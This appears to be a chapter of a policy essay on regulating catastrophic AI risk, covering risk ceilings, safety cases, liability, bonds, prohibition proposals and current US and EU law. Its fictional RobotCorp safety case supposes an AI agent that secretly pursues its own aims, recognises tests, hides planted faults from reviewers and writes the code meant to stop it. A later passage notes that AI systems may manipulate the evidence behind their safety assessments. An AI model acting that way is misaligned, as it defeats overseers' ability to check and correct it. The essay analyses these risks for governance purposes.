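A regulator could instead cap the risk directly. The AI Futures Project has suggested limiting the chance that a company causes an existential catastrophe to, for example, 1% a month, as estimated by outside assessors. Governments would also want to limit how long the cap delays development, in case a rival caught up. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines whether a regulator can promise both limits.

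As in Gan's model of racing laboratories, going from the Automated Coder to Top-Expert-Dominating AI takes 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. The regulator allows no stage of development to arrive more than 12 months late, so the whole transition can last at most 30 months. The risk ceiling is a hazard rate of about 1.6% a month for each of three companies, or 4.9% for all three together.

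Safety research builds a stock of knowledge, *S*, that reduces the danger of every later model. If *h* is the monthly hazard from running a model without any of this knowledge, the hazard with it is

h × e^(−S)

For the final model, *h* is about 57 times the ceiling. Bringing it down to the ceiling requires *S* to be at least ln 57, or about 4.05, which means halving the hazard almost six times. If the companies put all their computing power into safety research, and that research is as productive as Gan assumes, each halving takes 2.9 months and the whole reduction takes 17.2 months. If research is only a fraction *a* as productive, the reduction takes 17.2/*a* months, so no rule can meet both the ceiling and the 30-month limit unless *a* is at least 0.57.

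Even 0.57 may not be enough, because the companies also need computing power to develop the models. Gan therefore works out a policy that he can show is sufficient. For the first 12 months, the companies put all their computing power into safety research. By then the total supply has quadrupled, so they can repeat the full-speed schedule with an eighth of their computing power instead of half, and keep using the rest for safety research.

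This policy keeps both promises if *a* is at least 0.69. At 0.69, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with the 75% that Gan assumes for full speed. Customers would get nothing until month 30 and lose 13% of the value of five years of service. Gan leaves open whether any policy works when *a* is between 0.57 and 0.69.

### The number nobody has

Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research lowers the risk of catastrophe. As in the racing model, Gan assumes that a one-year pause at the start would cut the risk from 75% to 40%, based on the AI Futures Project's judgement of what safety cases could achieve. Small changes in this judgement matter a great deal. If the project had said 50%, Gan's formula would put research productivity at about 0.70 of his figure, just enough for his policy. If it had said 60%, productivity would be about 0.43 of his figure, and keeping both promises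 would be impossible under any policy. Few experts could say confidently which of these three guesses is best.

Gan also assumes that what researchers learn from weak models will protect people from much stronger ones. If half of that knowledge became useless as models advanced, his policy would need research to be more productive than he assumes. The assumption that knowledge carries over is one of the most doubtful for superintelligence, because methods that work on a system its overseers understand may fail on one they don't.

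The regulator has to choose whether a wrong guess about the productivity of safety research will change the delay or the danger. A ceiling keeps the danger fixed, so the delay changes. In one version of the rule, it is 12 months at the assumed productivity, 25 months at half of it and 52 at a quarter. If the regulator instead fixes the share of computing power for each use, the dates don't change, but if safety research achieved nothing, the companies would spend longer running dangerous models and the chance of catastrophe would rise by about five percentage points.

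A monthly ceiling also permits more total risk than it might seem to, so a government that cares about the total should cap the total. A combined hazard of 4.9% a month for 30 months gives a 77% chance of catastrophe, slightly more than at full speed. Gan's 8% is much lower because the hazard stays well below the ceiling for most of the period. Even at 1% a month each, three companies would together run a 59% risk over 30 months.

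Assessors would still have to estimate the hazard. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that one company's risk was below 1.6% a month would take more than 15 years without a catastrophe. Development would be over long before then, so the assessors would have to rely on arguments about why the system is safe.

### How a safety case works

Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil platforms after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The operator has to explain why its platform is acceptably safe, and the regulator can reject the explanation. A safety case consists of a claim, an argument that breaks the claim into smaller ones, and evidence for each smaller claim.

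*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) considers a fictional firm, RobotCorp, which makes robots that work beside people and wants an AI agent to write their software. The danger is that the agent secretly pursues its own aims. In a simple safety case, with evidence invented for the example, RobotCorp might claim that the agent will not cause a robot to injure anyone, and argue that three defences would all have to fail before that could happen.

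| Smaller claim | Evidence | How the claim could still be false |
|---|---|---|
| The agent won't plant dangerous faults | It planted none in 10,000 test tasks | The agent recognised the tests |
| Reviewers would find a planted fault | They found 95 of 100 faults that staff had hidden | The agent hides faults better than the staff do |
| The robot would stop before hurting someone | It stopped in every trial | The agent wrote some of the code that stops it |

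Suppose each of three defences has a 10% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.1%. But if there is a 5% chance that the agent is capable enough to defeat all three, the chance that they all fail rises to about 5.1%, roughly 50 times as high. The early reactor studies had the same problem with common-cause failures.

Confidence in a safety case also falls as its chain of claims gets longer. For a review to prevent an injury, the reviewers must see all the code, recognise the fault, report it, and get it fixed before the robot is sold. If each step is 95% likely given the ones before, the chance of all four is only about 81%. Barrett and colleagues identify three timing problems in their own safety case. Staff may respond too slowly after detecting a fault, the agent may become more capable during the period the case covers, and the bad code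 may already be in robots that customers have bought.

The evidence in a safety case may itself become unreliable. Anthropic warns that AI systems that can automate research may do much of the work behind the safety assessment and may also be good at manipulating evidence. If someone relies on such a system to check its own safety case, all the documents it produces amount to a single source of evidence.

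Touzet and colleagues point out that a safety case also doesn't usually estimate how likely a catastrophe is or how bad it would be. They want developers to model the paths from hazard to harm first and use the results in the safety case. Regulators who set a risk ceiling would need those results, because they can't compare an argument that a system is "acceptably safe" with a ceiling of 1% a month.

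### Whether anyone understands the case

In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a recent safety case. In 2009 an official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the danger, partly because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service must be safe instead of examining whether it was.

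Barrett and colleagues expect this to become more common with AI, because developers are in a hurry and can have AI systems write convincing documents that no person fully understands. They would have the decision-maker sign a statement claiming to understand the decision well enough. She would have to show that she can explain the safety argument, reason with it, predict what would happen in new situations, challenge it, and revise it when the facts change. She would have to do the same for the system, the decision, and how her organisation has framed it. She would also list what she doesn't understand and say whether it matters.

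They also ask developers to list the simplifications in a safety case and show that each is true enough for the decision. RobotCorp's use of 100 planted faults is one such simplification. It is useful if the agent's own faults would be about as hard to find as the planted ones, and misleading otherwise.

Barrett and colleagues devised tests for decision-makers but have not yet given them to anyone, so nobody knows whether they distinguish real understanding from good preparation. A chief executive could also understand every step of an argument that is wrong. The method is more useful when she fails, because if nobody understands a superintelligence well enough to approve it, nobody can honestly sign the statement, and the decision-maker has a reason to refuse without estimating any probability.

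In September 2026 OpenAI proposed that developers should have to make a safety case before training frontier models. A rule that required one only before release would have come too late for the attack on Hugging Face. But before training, a developer has no finished model to test, so it would have to argue from earlier models, forecasts of the new model's capabilities, and the strength of its containment. The rule's effect would depend on how strictly regulators judged that argument, since accepting weak cases would only add paperwork and insisting on strong ones might stop the most ambitious training runs.

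### Liability and insurance

If companies had to pay for all the harm they caused, they would have a reason to prevent it, and lawmakers would not need to know which precautions work. But a company can't pay more than it owns, and Steven Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that any harm beyond that amount doesn't affect its decisions.

Suppose a disaster would cost $16 trillion, about what Russell estimated for COVID, and a precaution would cut its chance by 0.1 percentage points. The precaution is worth $16 billion to society. But a company with $1 trillion in assets can lose at most that amount, so the precaution is worth only $1 billion to the company. If it costs $5 billion, the company won't take it. After an extinction, no one could enforce liability at all.

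Insurance has the same limit, since insurers can also go bankrupt. They can cover many house fires because few houses burn in the same year, whereas an AI catastrophe could lead to claims on all their policies at once. American nuclear operators share an insurance pool of roughly $16 billion, and beyond that Congress would have to decide who pays. Insurance could still work well for moderate AI accidents. An insurer that expected to pay for a break-in like the one at Hugging Face would inspect a developer's containment and charge more if it was poor.

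The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed a way around the limit in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When a company causes a smaller accident that could have been a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for the risk it took, so the company would pay while it still could. But the court would need to know how likely the accident was to become a catastrophe. As with the nuclear-style scores for the Hugging Face attack, estimates of one in 100 and one in a million are both defensible. With a possible loss of $16 trillion, the first gives damages of $160 billion and the second $16 million.

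*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes that AI companies, cloud providers and government agencies register their if-then plans with a public authority. These plans would include what they will do after prevention fails, which current company policies largely neglect. A company could deposit a bond and lose it if it failed to act when its own trigger was met. The authority would need to establish only whether the trigger had occurred and whether the company had acted. However, the bond would have to exceed what the company gained by continuing. If a three-month pause cost $15 billion in revenue, a $1 billion bond would do little to deter the company from continuing. Companies might also choose triggers that were unlikely to be met.

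### Prohibition until safety is shown

In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, calls on governments to ban superintelligence now instead of waiting for another warning shot. The *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), organised by the Future of Life Institute, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support for it and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for an international ban in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

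The case for prohibition rests on the weaknesses of the other instruments. Companies can withdraw their promises, assessors can't measure the hazard, and liability comes too late. A government can prohibit a system without knowing the probability of catastrophe, and if the evidence never becomes clear, the default is that nobody builds it. That is a sensible default for an irreversible harm, at least if one thinks the risk is substantial.

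One objection to prohibiting superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe is that they may be unable to show this without building it. Supporters can reply that researchers could study weaker systems, or design new ones that they can prove are safe in specific ways. But nobody has said how much of this evidence would be enough. If a few sceptical scientists can always deny that there is a consensus, the prohibition is permanent in practice. That would harm people who would have benefited from new medicines, and any country whose rivals ignored the ban.

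A prohibition also needs a line that developers can recognise before they cross it. Nobody can inspect a superintelligence that doesn't exist, so the law would have to name something measurable, such as the computing power used in training or scores on tests of AI research. A line set too high may let a developer legally build something uncontrollable, while one set too low would ban useful systems.

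A strict safety-case rule is similar to a prohibition because, under both, the developer cannot proceed until it proves safety. A licensing body that rejected every inadequate safety case would have much the same effect as a ban, but it could approve a specialised medical system while refusing a general one. It could also come under pressure to approve each new model because the last one had caused no disaster, whereas lawmakers would have to repeal a ban openly.

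### What the law requires so far

Current law mostly requires companies to plan, disclose and report. In the European Union, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. Regulators presume that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Companies can show that they comply by following the Code of Practice, under which they model these risks and, in most cases, let outside experts evaluate their models.

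California's Senate Bill 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires incidents to be reported within 72 hours. Illinois has also passed a law. Anthropic says voluntary policies like its own helped shape the laws in California, New York and Europe. The outside audits promised in the White House accord remain voluntary.

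California, New York and the European Union largely let companies decide how much catastrophic risk is acceptable. A company can comply with California's law by publishing a weak plan and following it. The law lets officials and the public compare that plan with what the company's competitors do, but it doesn't set a maximum risk or require the company to get permission before training a more dangerous model.
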